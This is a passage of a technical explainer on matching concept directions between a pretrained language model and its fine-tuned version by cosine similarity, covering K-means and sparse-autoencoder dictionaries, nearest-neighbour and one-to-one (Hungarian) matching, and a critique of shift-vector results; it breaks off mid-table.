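# Matching concepts between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version by cosine similarity

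## What a concept direction is and why two model versions need matching

Matching concepts by cosine similarity is a way to find out what further training changed inside a neural network. Researchers extract one set of vectors from the model before that training and another set from the model after it. Each vector stands for one concept, such as "street" or "text in French". They then compare the two sets and pair each vector in the first with one in the second. If the paired vectors point in almost the same direction, the concept probably survived the training. If a vector has no close partner, the concept may have changed or disappeared, but there are other possible explanations. Much of the method's difficulty is in telling these explanations apart.

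Researchers usually match concepts between versions of language models, which rarely reach users without further training after pretraining, the first and longest stage. The two versions are the base model, before this further training, and the fine-tuned model, after it. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), for example, matches concepts of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, with those of Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of it.

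### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a series of layers then revises that vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, an activation has 1,152 numbers, so it is a point in a 1,152-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer.

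The layers revise the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: the token's first vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, write one step of it as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

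Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. The term $a_l$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on this token alone. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

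Parekh and colleagues take their concepts from the residual stream because it combines everything the model has computed up to that layer, whereas $a_l$ and $m_l$ hold only one layer's contribution. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number or size of the layers, so layer 12 of the base model has an obvious counterpart in layer 12 of the fine-tuned model.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in the matrices that each layer multiplies activations by. Fine-tuning trains a model further after its weights are already good, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

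Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is a cheaper alternative. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where $d$ is 12,288. For a square matrix of that size, a rank of two means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 151 million.

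LoRA training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model is identical to the base model. Full fine-tuning also begins from the base model's weights. With either method, the base model and the version being fine-tuned produce identical activations on every input before the first training step.

### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a vector can stand for a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 formulation in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If a model has a direction $\phi$ for French text, the projection $\phi \cdot h$, which measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $\phi$, should be large on French tokens and small on others.

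A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Simple linear classifiers, called probes, can often detect a property of the text from activations alone. Adding a single vector, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model's output towards a chosen behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, covers both results. It also covers representations that are not well described as linear, and it treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation, not a universal law. *Beyond Linear Concepts* looks for concepts that occupy curved surfaces. Such a concept has no single direction to match, so comparing directions will at best capture parts of it.

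### Two ways to extract a dictionary

A dictionary is the whole set of concept directions extracted from one version at one layer, and $K$ is the number of directions in it. To build one, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through the model and stack the activations as the columns of a matrix $Z$. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$Z \approx UV$$

The $K$ columns of $U$ are the concept vectors. Each column of $V$ records how strongly the concepts are active on one input.

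In K-means clustering, the simplest version, each column of $V$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every activation belongs to exactly one concept. The algorithm starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each concept vector is the mean of one cluster. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) extracts 20 such concepts at a time from activations for a single word, such as "bus". K-means takes little compute and the means are easy to add and subtract, but it cannot represent an activation as a mixture of concepts.

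A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With the notation slightly condensed, the SAE that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity* computes

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

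where $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a fixed vector that every reconstruction shares, and $c_i$ is a number that the SAE learns. Each index $i$ is one latent, and each latent has two vectors:

- The encoder vector $e_i$ decides when the latent is active. The SAE takes its dot product with $x - b$ and adds $c_i$, and the function ReLU replaces a negative result with zero.
- The decoder vector $d_i$ is what the latent contributes. If latent 7 has an activation of 2.5 on some token, the SAE adds 2.5 times $d_7$ to the reconstruction.

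Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the $f_i(x)$, which leaves most latents at zero on any given token. Because so few are active at once, the dictionary can have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 512-dimensional activations. Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

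By convention, the decoder vector is the concept direction. The encoder vector can point in a different direction because it is used to detect the concept despite interference from all the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vectors used to represent and read a feature can be almost at right angles. They have to align closely only if both have lengths near 1. Reports of a match between SAE latents should therefore state which of the two vectors they compared.

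### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The vectors $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ have a dot product of $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. Both have length 5, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling $v$ to $(8, 6)$ doesn't change the cosine. The vector $(-4, 3)$ is at right angles to $u$, so their cosine is 0. The vector $(-3, -4)$ points in the opposite direction to $u$, so their cosine is −1.

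The method used to build the dictionary determines whether the sign of the cosine similarity matters. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAE decoder vectors, because a latent only adds its vector in the positive direction. For principal component analysis (PCA), another way of factoring $Z$, it takes the absolute value, because a principal component and its negative are the same component.

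### Why concept 7 need not match concept 7

The position of a concept in its dictionary carries no information. The SAE equation sums over the latents, so their order doesn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that if you shuffle the rows of the encoder matrix and rearrange the columns of the decoder matrix to match, the new SAE computes exactly the same function with exactly the same latents, although its weights may look very different. Likewise, in K-means, reordering the columns of $U$ and the rows of $V$ in the same way leaves the product $UV$ unchanged.

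Suppose the base dictionary lists "street", "red" and "crowd", and the fine-tuned dictionary lists the same three vectors as "crowd", "street" and "red". Comparing them position by position would pair each concept with an unrelated one and make it look as if fine-tuning had replaced everything. Computing the cosine of every base concept with every fine-tuned concept avoids this, because it gives a $K \times K$ table from which to choose partners. How to choose them is a separate question. Another separate issue is that two SAEs can learn partly different latents from the same model when only the random seed differs.

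### Why a cosine across two versions means anything

A cosine compares vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it makes sense only if each coordinate in one model corresponds to the same-numbered coordinate in the other. There is no reason to expect this of two models that started from different random weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that individual coordinates do have special significance, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. However, this does not give two separately trained models a common set of coordinates.

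In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two image models of the same design and width that had been trained on different collections of pictures. The models arranged the same inputs in a similar geometry, but the cosines between their raw activations were extremely low. The cosines rose substantially after the researchers fitted a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

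Matching is easier with a fine-tuned model because it starts with the base model's coordinates, though how much training changes them has to be measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of an instruction-following version of Gemma 3 1B separately on each of four tasks, then compared activations on held-out text before and after. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96. It was lowest at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers tested, after training on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the same task, it was 0.996 at layer 7.

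That is close enough for cosines across the versions to be informative, but the activations may still differ in important ways. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the resulting lists of latent activations. At layer 22, the cosine was 0.960 between the raw activations but 0.557 between the lists. Part of that gap may come from using the SAE on activations it was not trained for. Part could also arise because a large component common to both activations keeps the raw cosine high even when a small component changes completely. For example, the vectors $(10, 2, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 2)$ have a cosine of 0.96, although they are orthogonal once the shared 10 is removed.

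### What a comparison should find out

For each concept, the comparison should be able to tell apart five outcomes:

- Kept: the fine-tuned model has a concept that is active on the same inputs and affects the output in the same way.
- Refined: the concept is still recognisable but has become narrower or picked up new associations.
- Split: several narrower concepts now cover what one base concept covered.
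- Lost: nothing in the fine-tuned model corresponds to the base concept.
- Newly formed: the fine-tuned model has a concept with no counterpart in the base model.

Khayatan and colleagues saw most of these changes when they fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, to pay more attention to places. Some of the concepts for "bus" shifted only slightly towards place words, while others changed completely. Several base concepts could also be closest to the same fine-tuned concept, which looks like the reverse of a split.

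In practice, it also matters whether a tool built on the base model still works on the fine-tuned one. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect things such as harmful requests and personal information, froze the probes, and tested them again after the models had changed. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC had fallen by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Across all the updates tested, including ones that only compressed the model, it fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for personal-information probes and 8% for refusal probes. New probes trained on the changed activations typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived, but the old probes no longer detected it properly. Duan did not investigate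 which directions inside the models had moved, which is the kind of detail concept matching is supposed to provide.

Steering vectors also carry over in part. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned models gave their base models 28% to 74% of the gain that the base models got from their own vectors. The paper interprets this as a sign that the relevant directions are largely preserved. "Partly preserved" would be safer for the lower end of that range, and a gain in test scores cannot show whether the vector still acts through the same concept.

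## Extracting the concepts and finding each one's nearest neighbour

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each base concept the fine-tuned concept with which it has the highest cosine similarity. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs, the layer and the token position.
2. Run both versions on the inputs and collect their activations.
3. Extract $K$ concept directions from each version's activations.
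4. Compute the cosine of every base concept with every fine-tuned concept.
5. For each base concept, pick the fine-tuned concept with the highest cosine.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic. What a cosine means depends more on the choices made in the first three.

The study of LLaVA by Khayatan and colleagues follows this procedure. LLaVA combines an image encoder, a language model with 7 billion parameters (Vicuna-1.5), and a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process like tokens. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the language model separately on three subsets of Visual Genome, a dataset of images with descriptions. They selected the subsets by keyword. About 27,000 samples mentioned places such as "beach" or "museum", about 21,000 mentioned colours, and about 5,000 mentioned sentiments such as "grumpy" or "serene". This selection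 makes it fairly clear in advance what each fine-tuning should change, so the study is a good case for testing a matching method.

### Inputs, layer and token position

Both versions should receive the same inputs. If the base model were given images of streets and the fine-tuned model images of beaches, their concepts would differ even with identical weights. The inputs don't have to come from the fine-tuning data. Khayatan and colleagues used images from COCO, a captioning dataset whose captions usually describe the main object and not its surroundings, so any extra emphasis on places comes from the model and not from images chosen to show places.

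They analysed one word at a time, using a method from Parekh and colleagues. For "dog", the method keeps the images where both the model's caption and the human caption contain "dog". It then takes the activation at the first position where the model outputs the word. All these activations lead to the same word, so the concepts mostly describe differences between dogs. Parekh and colleagues found concepts for black dogs, brown dogs, long hair and running dogs, as well as one for hot dogs.

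The two models write their own captions, which complicates the comparison. The base model might write "a brown dog" where the fine-tuned model writes "a beach with a dog". An activation contains information from earlier tokens, so the two activations for "dog" can differ partly because the preceding words do. The fine-tuned model might also leave the word out. In the first version of their paper, Khayatan and colleagues measured the change between models only on images where both produced the word. Feeding both models the same fixed caption instead removes the difference in wording, but it no longer shows how each model represents the text it would write itself.

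The layer affects how easy the concepts are to interpret. Parekh and colleagues tested how well the words decoded from a concept in a 32-layer language model fitted the images on which it was most active. In the early layers, the words fitted no better than random ones, but the fit improved noticeably between about layers 20 and 25. Late layers are therefore a sensible choice if the concepts need names, but a comparison at one layer gives little information about changes at the others.

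### Extracting $K$ concepts from each version

Running the base and fine-tuned models produces activation matrices $A$ and $B$, respectively, each with one column per image. Factoring them separately, as $A \approx UV$ and $B \approx U'V'$, gives the base concepts $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and the fine-tuned concepts $u'_1, \dots, u'_K$. Khayatan and colleagues use K-means for the factorization, with $K = 20$.

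K-means groups the fine-tuned activations without using the base clusters, so a concept and its partner can differ because fine-tuning moved the activations or because K-means divided them into different groups. The cosine alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

### The table of cosines

The next step is to fill a $K \times K$ table $S$ and find the largest entry in each row:

$$S_{ij} = \cos(u_i, u'_j), \qquad m(i) = \arg\max_j S_{ij}$$

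Here $m(i)$ is the index of the fine-tuned concept matched to base concept $i$. For $K = 20$ there are 400 cosines, and the quickest way to compute them is to scale every vector to length 1 and multiply the two matrices. An SAE with 131,072 latents would need about 17 billion cosines, so it is better to compute a block of rows at a time and store only the best match in each row.

This invented example has three concepts on each side:

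| Base concept | Fine-tuned "street" | Fine-tuned "crowd" | Fine-tuned "harbour" | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "street" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | "street" |
| "red" | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 | "street" |
| "crowd" | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.75 | "crowd" |

"Red" has no real counterpart, but it still gets a partner because every row has a largest entry. Its cosine of 0.84 is only slightly higher than the cosines between several pairs of unrelated concepts in the table, which are nearly 0.8. Concepts for a single word often have high cosines even when they are unrelated, because their vectors share a large common component.

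**Signed or absolute cosine.** For K-means, the search should use the signed cosine. The opposite of a cluster's mean is not the mean of that cluster, so a cosine of −0.9 is not a match. The same applies to semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF), which represents an activation as a mixture of concepts in nonnegative amounts. Principal components have no fixed sign, so for PCA the search should use $|S_{ij}|$. With the signed cosine, it would pass over a reversed copy of a component at −0.98 and choose an unrelated component at 0.05. When a matched pair has a negative cosine, one of the two components should also be reversed before decoding them into words. Otherwise the two word lists could look unrelated, because the highest-scoring words for $-u$ are the lowest-scoring words for $u$.

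**Direction of search.** A search from base to fine-tuned concepts can find base concepts that may have been lost, but it can miss new ones. In the table, "harbour" is not the nearest neighbour of any base concept, so it is missing from the list of pairs. A search in the other direction takes the largest entry in each column and pairs "harbour" with the base concept "street" at only 0.78, which suggests that "harbour" may be new. However, "red" is not the nearest neighbour of any fine-tuned concept, so this search misses it. Finding both lost and new concepts requires searching in both directions, which needs no extra cosines.

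### Reading a concept as words

A cosine doesn't show what a concept is about. To find out, Khayatan and colleagues multiply the concept vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if it were an activation from the last layer. The highest-scoring words then describe the concept:

$$T(u) = \text{the } N \text{ words with the highest scores in } W_U u$$

Parekh and colleagues take the top 15 tokens and keep only English words of at least three letters, excluding very common ones such as "the". The result is approximate because the formula leaves out the normalisation that the model performs on an activation before applying $W_U$. It also leaves out the further layers that activations from earlier layers would pass through before reaching $W_U$.

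The images on which a concept is most active also describe it. They can show what a vague list of words refers to, or that two concepts with similar words are active on different kinds of image.

Word overlap (T-Overlap) measures the similarity of two word lists:

$$\text{T-Overlap}(u, u') = 100 \times \frac{|T(u) \cap T(u')|}{|T(u)|}$$

If the list for $u$ has ten words and four of them also appear in the list for $u'$, the overlap is 40%. The formula divides by the length of the first list, so the order of the lists matters if filtering leaves them with different lengths. For example, if a list of eight words and a list of twelve share six, the overlap is 75% when the shorter list comes first and 50% when the longer one does.

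An overlap of 40% or 50% may be weak evidence that two concepts match. Parekh and colleagues, using a different multimodal model, measured how many words different concepts in a single dictionary shared. With K-means, the average overlap was 37% for "train", 49% for "bus" and 50% for "dog" and "cat". The average was between 9% and 18% with Semi-NMF, and at most 1.5% with PCA. They preferred Semi-NMF partly because its concepts overlapped less than those from K-means. PCA's concepts overlapped even less, but they described new images less well.

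Much of the overlap probably comes from words that fit every concept for the chosen object. Khayatan and colleagues left out words that occurred in many of the concepts for "bus", such as "bus" and "vehicle", when they displayed those concepts, but the formula for word overlap doesn't exclude them. Removing these common words before calculating the overlap would make the score more informative.

### Refined and completely changed concepts

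Khayatan and colleagues calculated the word overlap between each base concept and its nearest neighbour. The scores varied widely, both between concepts and between the three fine-tunings. They describe two main outcomes. Some concepts are refined and have a relatively high overlap with their nearest neighbour, while others change completely and have a relatively low overlap. No fixed threshold separates the two groups.

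Their examples from the places version show a range of changes. Each lists a few of the decoded words:

- A concept with the words "view", "city", "black" and "street" is paired with one for "building", "tall", "city" and "street". It remains a concept about city scenes.
- "Photograph", "slice", "plate" and "hand" become "plate", "table", "piece" and "restaurant". The food is still there, but the fine-tuned concept adds the place where people eat it.
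- "Large", "shot", "middle" and "photograph" become "zoo", "bunch", "green" and "forest", with no words in common.

The second pair shares only one of the four displayed words, but Khayatan and colleagues count it as refined because the images or words still relate to the original concept. This seems reasonable, though a reader who looked only at the shared words might have put the concept in the other group.

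Some of the new words for "bus", such as "district" and "crossing", were not among the keywords used to select the fine-tuning data. The model therefore used related place words more prominently, as well as becoming more likely to produce the keywords themselves.

The completely changed concepts include both those that disappear and those that emerge. If a base concept has a low similarity score with its nearest fine-tuned neighbour, the base concept may have disappeared. The low score doesn't show that the neighbour is new, because the neighbour might closely match another base concept. Showing that a fine-tuned concept is new requires comparing it with every base concept and finding no close match.

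Several base concepts can have the same nearest fine-tuned concept, as Khayatan and colleagues note. At least one of the 20 fine-tuned concepts then has no partner. The base concepts may really have merged, but there are less interesting explanations. For example, the mean of a large, varied fine-tuned cluster can be fairly close to many base concepts without matching any of them well.

### How similarity falls during training

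To follow the concepts during training, Khayatan and colleagues used another multimodal model that needed less memory, built on OPT-6.7B, a language model about the same size as LLaVA's. They extracted the concepts again at several points and found each base concept's nearest neighbour. Both the cosine and the word overlap fell steadily in all three fine-tunings.

Two of the 20 concepts for "dog" were about hot dogs, and fine-tuning changed them less than most of the others. This is encouraging for the method, since a concept about food has less to do with where a dog is or how it feels. The three fine-tunings are harder to compare because training lasted about 17,000 iterations for places, 13,000 for colours and 3,300 for sentiments. A difference between the final scores could reflect the amount of training as well as the subject.

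A lower cosine shows that the fine-tuned vector points in a different direction, but the concept may still be active on the same images. If fine-tuning shifts the representations of all the images of running dogs in the same way, they can remain a distinct group in a new position. Khayatan and colleagues' next experiment, on shift vectors, provides some evidence about whether this happens.

### Shift vectors

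A shift vector is the average change in the activations that belong to one base concept. Let $A_k$ be the set of images for which base concept $k$ is the most active concept. Each image $m$ in this set has an activation $a_m$ in the base model and $b_m$ in the fine-tuned model. Khayatan and colleagues calculate the average change and add it to the base concept:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m), \qquad u_k^s = u_k + \alpha \Delta_k$$

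The number $\alpha$ controls the size of the shift and is normally 1. The vector $u_k^s$ is the shifted concept. If it is close to the matched fine-tuned concept, the shift counts as having recovered that concept. The test uses a one-to-one matching so that every fine-tuned concept is included.

The shift usually brought concepts much closer to their partners. In a figure showing five concepts from the OPT-based model, Khayatan and colleagues report cosines of 0.60 to 0.72 between concepts and their partners before the shift, and 0.90 to 0.99 after it. In LLaVA, they tested 14 words, including "dog", "boat" and "laptop", and most shifted concepts also shared more words with their partners than the original concepts did.

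They then asked why some concepts were recovered better than others. Their measure of recovery is the relative increase in cosine:

$$CR_k = \frac{\cos(u'_{m(k)}, u_k^s) - \cos(u'_{m(k)}, u_k)}{\cos(u'_{m(k)}, u_k)}$$

An increase from 0.60 to 0.90 gives a recovery of 0.5. They compared recovery with shift consistency, the average cosine between the individual changes $b_m - a_m$ and their mean $\Delta_k$. Consistency is high when fine-tuning moves all the images of a concept in nearly the same direction. Across the concepts for "dog", "person", "bus" and "car", the correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments.

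Khayatan and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that consistent shifts recover concepts better. That may be true, but the two measures are also connected mathematically. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so concepts that moved further from their original direction have more room to improve. A concept that starts at 0.90 can have a recovery of at most 0.11, while one that starts at 0.60 can reach 0.67.

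They also tend to have more consistent shifts. If every individual change has the same length $L$, then

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} \frac{(b_m - a_m) \cdot \Delta_k}{L\,\|\Delta_k\|} = \frac{\|\Delta_k\|^2}{L\,\|\Delta_k\|} = \frac{\|\Delta_k\|}{L}$$

In this case, a more consistent shift is a longer average shift. The real lengths differ, but Khayatan and colleagues found that their average was similar across the concepts for "dog", with a standard deviation below 10% of the mean in each fine-tuning. Some of the correlation could therefore arise because consistent shifts are longer and so leave more room for recovery.

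### What recovery means for K-means concepts

With K-means, the shifted concept has a simple meaning. Since each base concept $u_k$ is the mean, or centroid, of its cluster, adding the shift vector with $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$u_k^s = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} b_m$$

The base activations cancel out, leaving the mean of the fine-tuned activations for the same images. The base model affects this mean only through the choice of images.

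The matched fine-tuned concept is also a mean of fine-tuned activations, over the images in its own cluster. The recovery test therefore compares two averages from the same model. If the two clusters contain the same images, the averages are identical and recovery is perfect, no matter how much fine-tuning changed the activations.

For example, suppose a base cluster contains two images, with activations $(4, 0)$ and $(4, 2)$. Its centroid is $(4, 1)$. After fine-tuning, the activations of the same images are $(0, 5)$ and $(2, 5)$, so the average shift is $(-3, 4)$ and the shifted concept is $(1, 5)$. If K-means keeps the two images together, the fine-tuned centroid is also $(1, 5)$. The shift therefore raises the base concept's cosine similarity to the fine-tuned centroid from 0.43 to 1.

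Now suppose a third image, from a different base cluster, has a fine-tuned activation of $(3, 4)$. K-means groups it with the second image and leaves the first on its own. The matched fine-tuned centroid is now $(2.5, 4.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.68 with the base concept and 0.95 with the shifted concept. These numbers resemble the published ones, even though half of the original cluster has been replaced. A high cosine after the shift is therefore only weak evidence that the two clusters contain the same images, especially if all the activations for a word are similar.

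The cancellation is exact only if the centroid and the shift are averages over the same images. The first version of the paper computed the shift only from images that both models had captioned with the chosen word. If the base clusters also included other images, a small difference would remain, equal to the mean base activation of the whole cluster minus that of the shared images.

This also explains why $\alpha = 1$ worked well. Khayatan and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that 1 was best for colours and sentiments and close to best for places. At $\alpha = 1$, the shifted concept is an actual mean of fine-tuned activations. At other values, it stops short of that mean or goes past it.

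The first version said that many concepts had word overlaps close to 100% and called this full recovery. The published version says more cautiously that shifting the concepts partially recovers the fine-tuned ones, but it still says that most fine-tuned concepts "can be reconstructed from the original model". The derivation supports only the narrower conclusion that many images grouped together in the base model probably remain close together after fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the base model already contained the fine-tuned concepts, because calculating the shift requires the fine-tuned model's activations. Khayatan and colleagues point out that once someone has calculated the shift vectors, they can apply them without running the fine-tuned model again. That could be useful for steering, but it doesn't show where the concepts came from.

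Two more tests would make the result easier to interpret. The first would shift every concept for a word by the same vector, the average change over all the word's images. If this works almost as well as the separate shift vectors, most of the recovery comes from a movement that all the concepts share. The second would divide the number of images that two matched clusters share by the number that appear in either. If a base cluster has 100 images, its partner has 120 and they share 80, the result is $80/140$, or 57%. This measures whether the same images stayed together, without using the cosine.

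## One-to-one matching and concepts without a partner

A nearest-neighbour search treats each row of the table separately, so several base concepts can end up with the same partner. This invented table contains such a collision between base concepts B1 to B3 and fine-tuned concepts F1 to F3.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

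The nearest neighbour of both B1 and B2 is F1. The nearest neighbour of B3 is F2, with a cosine similarity of only 0.50. F3 is not the nearest neighbour of any concept.

B1 and B2 may have been similar before fine-tuning rather than merged by it. Their cosines of 0.92 and 0.91 with their shared partner correspond to angles of about 23 and 24.5 degrees, so B1 and B2 are at most about 47.5 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.67. The cosines within the base dictionary should be computed before a collision is interpreted as a merger, because a shared partner is little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning if the two base concepts were already near-duplicates.

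Some collisions also happen by chance. Matching each of 20 base concepts to a random one of 20 fine-tuned concepts would leave about seven fine-tuned concepts unmatched. If a real comparison leaves about that many unmatched, the collisions alone are poor evidence of mergers.

### The assignment problem

One-to-one matching rules out collisions by choosing all the pairs together. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if base concept $i$ is paired with fine-tuned concept $j$, and 0 otherwise. The best one-to-one matching, or bijection, solves

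$$\min_{g} \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j g_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_i g_{ij} = 1, \quad g_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The two sums require exactly one partner for every base concept and every fine-tuned concept. Exactly $K$ of the $g_{ij}$ equal 1, so the total cost is $K$ minus the total cosine of the chosen pairs, and minimising the cost maximises the total cosine. This is the linear assignment problem, which Khayatan and colleagues solve for their shift-vector test.

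Three concepts on each side allow six bijections. In the example, their total cosines range from 1.00 to 2.21. The best one pairs B1 with F2, B2 with F1 and B3 with F3:

$$0.90 + 0.91 + 0.40 = 2.21$$

B1 gives up 0.02 by moving to its second-best partner, which lets B2 keep a partner at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.60.

The two dictionaries don't need to be the same size. In *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2024) match sets of mutational signatures (patterns of mutations in cancer genomes) by pairing each signature in the smaller set with a different one in the larger set. Matching 20 base concepts with 30 fine-tuned concepts this way always leaves ten fine-tuned concepts without a partner, however similar the models are, so lacking a partner is not evidence that a concept is new. The match rate also depends on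 which dictionary it is calculated for. Fifteen good pairs cover 75% of the 20 base concepts but 50% of the 30 fine-tuned concepts.

### How the Hungarian algorithm works

The number of possible one-to-one matchings soon grows too large to check them all. With 20 concepts on each side, there are about 2.4 billion billion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best matching without listing every one.

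Every bijection uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting a number from a whole row lowers every bijection's total by the same amount and doesn't change which bijection has the lowest total. The same is true of columns. The algorithm subtracts numbers in this way to create zeros, while keeping all the entries at zero or above. If it finds a bijection that uses only zeros, no other bijection can have a lower total.

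For the example, the steps are:

1. Convert the cosines to costs, $1 - S_{ij}$. The rows become (0.08, 0.10, 0.90), (0.09, 0.40, 0.80) and (0.70, 0.50, 0.60).
2. Subtract the smallest entry of each row from that row. This gives (0, 0.02, 0.82), (0, 0.31, 0.71) and (0.20, 0, 0.10).
3. Subtract the smallest entry of each column from that column. Only the third column changes, and the rows are now (0, 0.02, 0.72), (0, 0.31, 0.61) and (0.20, 0, 0).
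4. Look for a bijection that uses only zeros. There is none yet, because the only zero for both B1 and B2 is in the F1 column.
5. Create another zero by subtracting 0.02 from the first two rows and adding 0.02 to the first column. The rows become (0, 0, 0.70), (0, 0.29, 0.59) and (0.22, 0, 0).
6. Look again. B1–F2, B2–F1 and B3–F3 are now all zeros, so this is the best bijection.

Step 5 resolves the collision. Moving B1 to its next-best partner lowers its cosine similarity by 0.02, while moving B2 would lower its similarity by 0.31, so the algorithm moves B1. Larger tables may need many such steps.

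The time one-to-one matching takes grows with the cube of the number of concepts. It is negligible for 20 concepts but matters for large SAEs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, matched SAEs with 131,000 latents using the implementation in SciPy, a Python library, which took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The table of cosines alone takes up 137 GB at eight bytes per entry. With cubic growth, SAEs half that size would need about an hour. A nearest-neighbour search uses much less memory because it never needs the whole table at once.

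### Greedy matching

Greedy matching is a quicker way to get a one-to-one matching. It takes the highest cosine in the table, removes that row and column, and repeats. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses it to pair SAE latents from two language models. The paper uses the correlation between the latents' activations instead of cosines, so the models don't need to share coordinates.

In the example, greedy matching first pairs B1 with F1 at a cosine of 0.92. The best remaining pair is B2–F2 at 0.60, which leaves B3–F3 at 0.40. The total is 1.92, compared with 2.21 for the best bijection. B2 appears to have changed a good deal, even though its cosine with F1 is 0.91. With greedy matching, a low matched cosine may only mean that the concept's better partner was already matched.

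### Why a weak pair is not a changed concept

The best bijection and greedy matching both pair B3 with F3, with a cosine similarity of 0.40. They are paired because every concept must have a partner and these two were left over. F3 isn't the closest fine-tuned concept to B3, and the pairing is no reason to think that fine-tuning turned B3 into F3.

A better reading is that B3 may have been lost and F3 may be new. In a larger dictionary, either could have happened without the other. To show that B3 became F3, researchers would need further evidence, such as both being active on many of the same inputs.

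Forced pairs also distort averages. The mean matched cosine of the best bijection is 0.74, but it is 0.905 without the B3–F3 pair. A mean of 0.74 could also come from three concepts that had all changed moderately, so a comparison should report every matched cosine as well as the mean.

One-to-one matching also affects the shift-vector test. A base concept's cosine with its assigned partner can't be higher than its cosine with its nearest neighbour, and it may be much lower. Some of the pairs that Khayatan and colleagues tested may therefore have started with a low cosine because the matching forced them together, which left more room for the shift to raise it.

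A concept without a real counterpart can even break up a good pair. Suppose there are only two concepts on each side:

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
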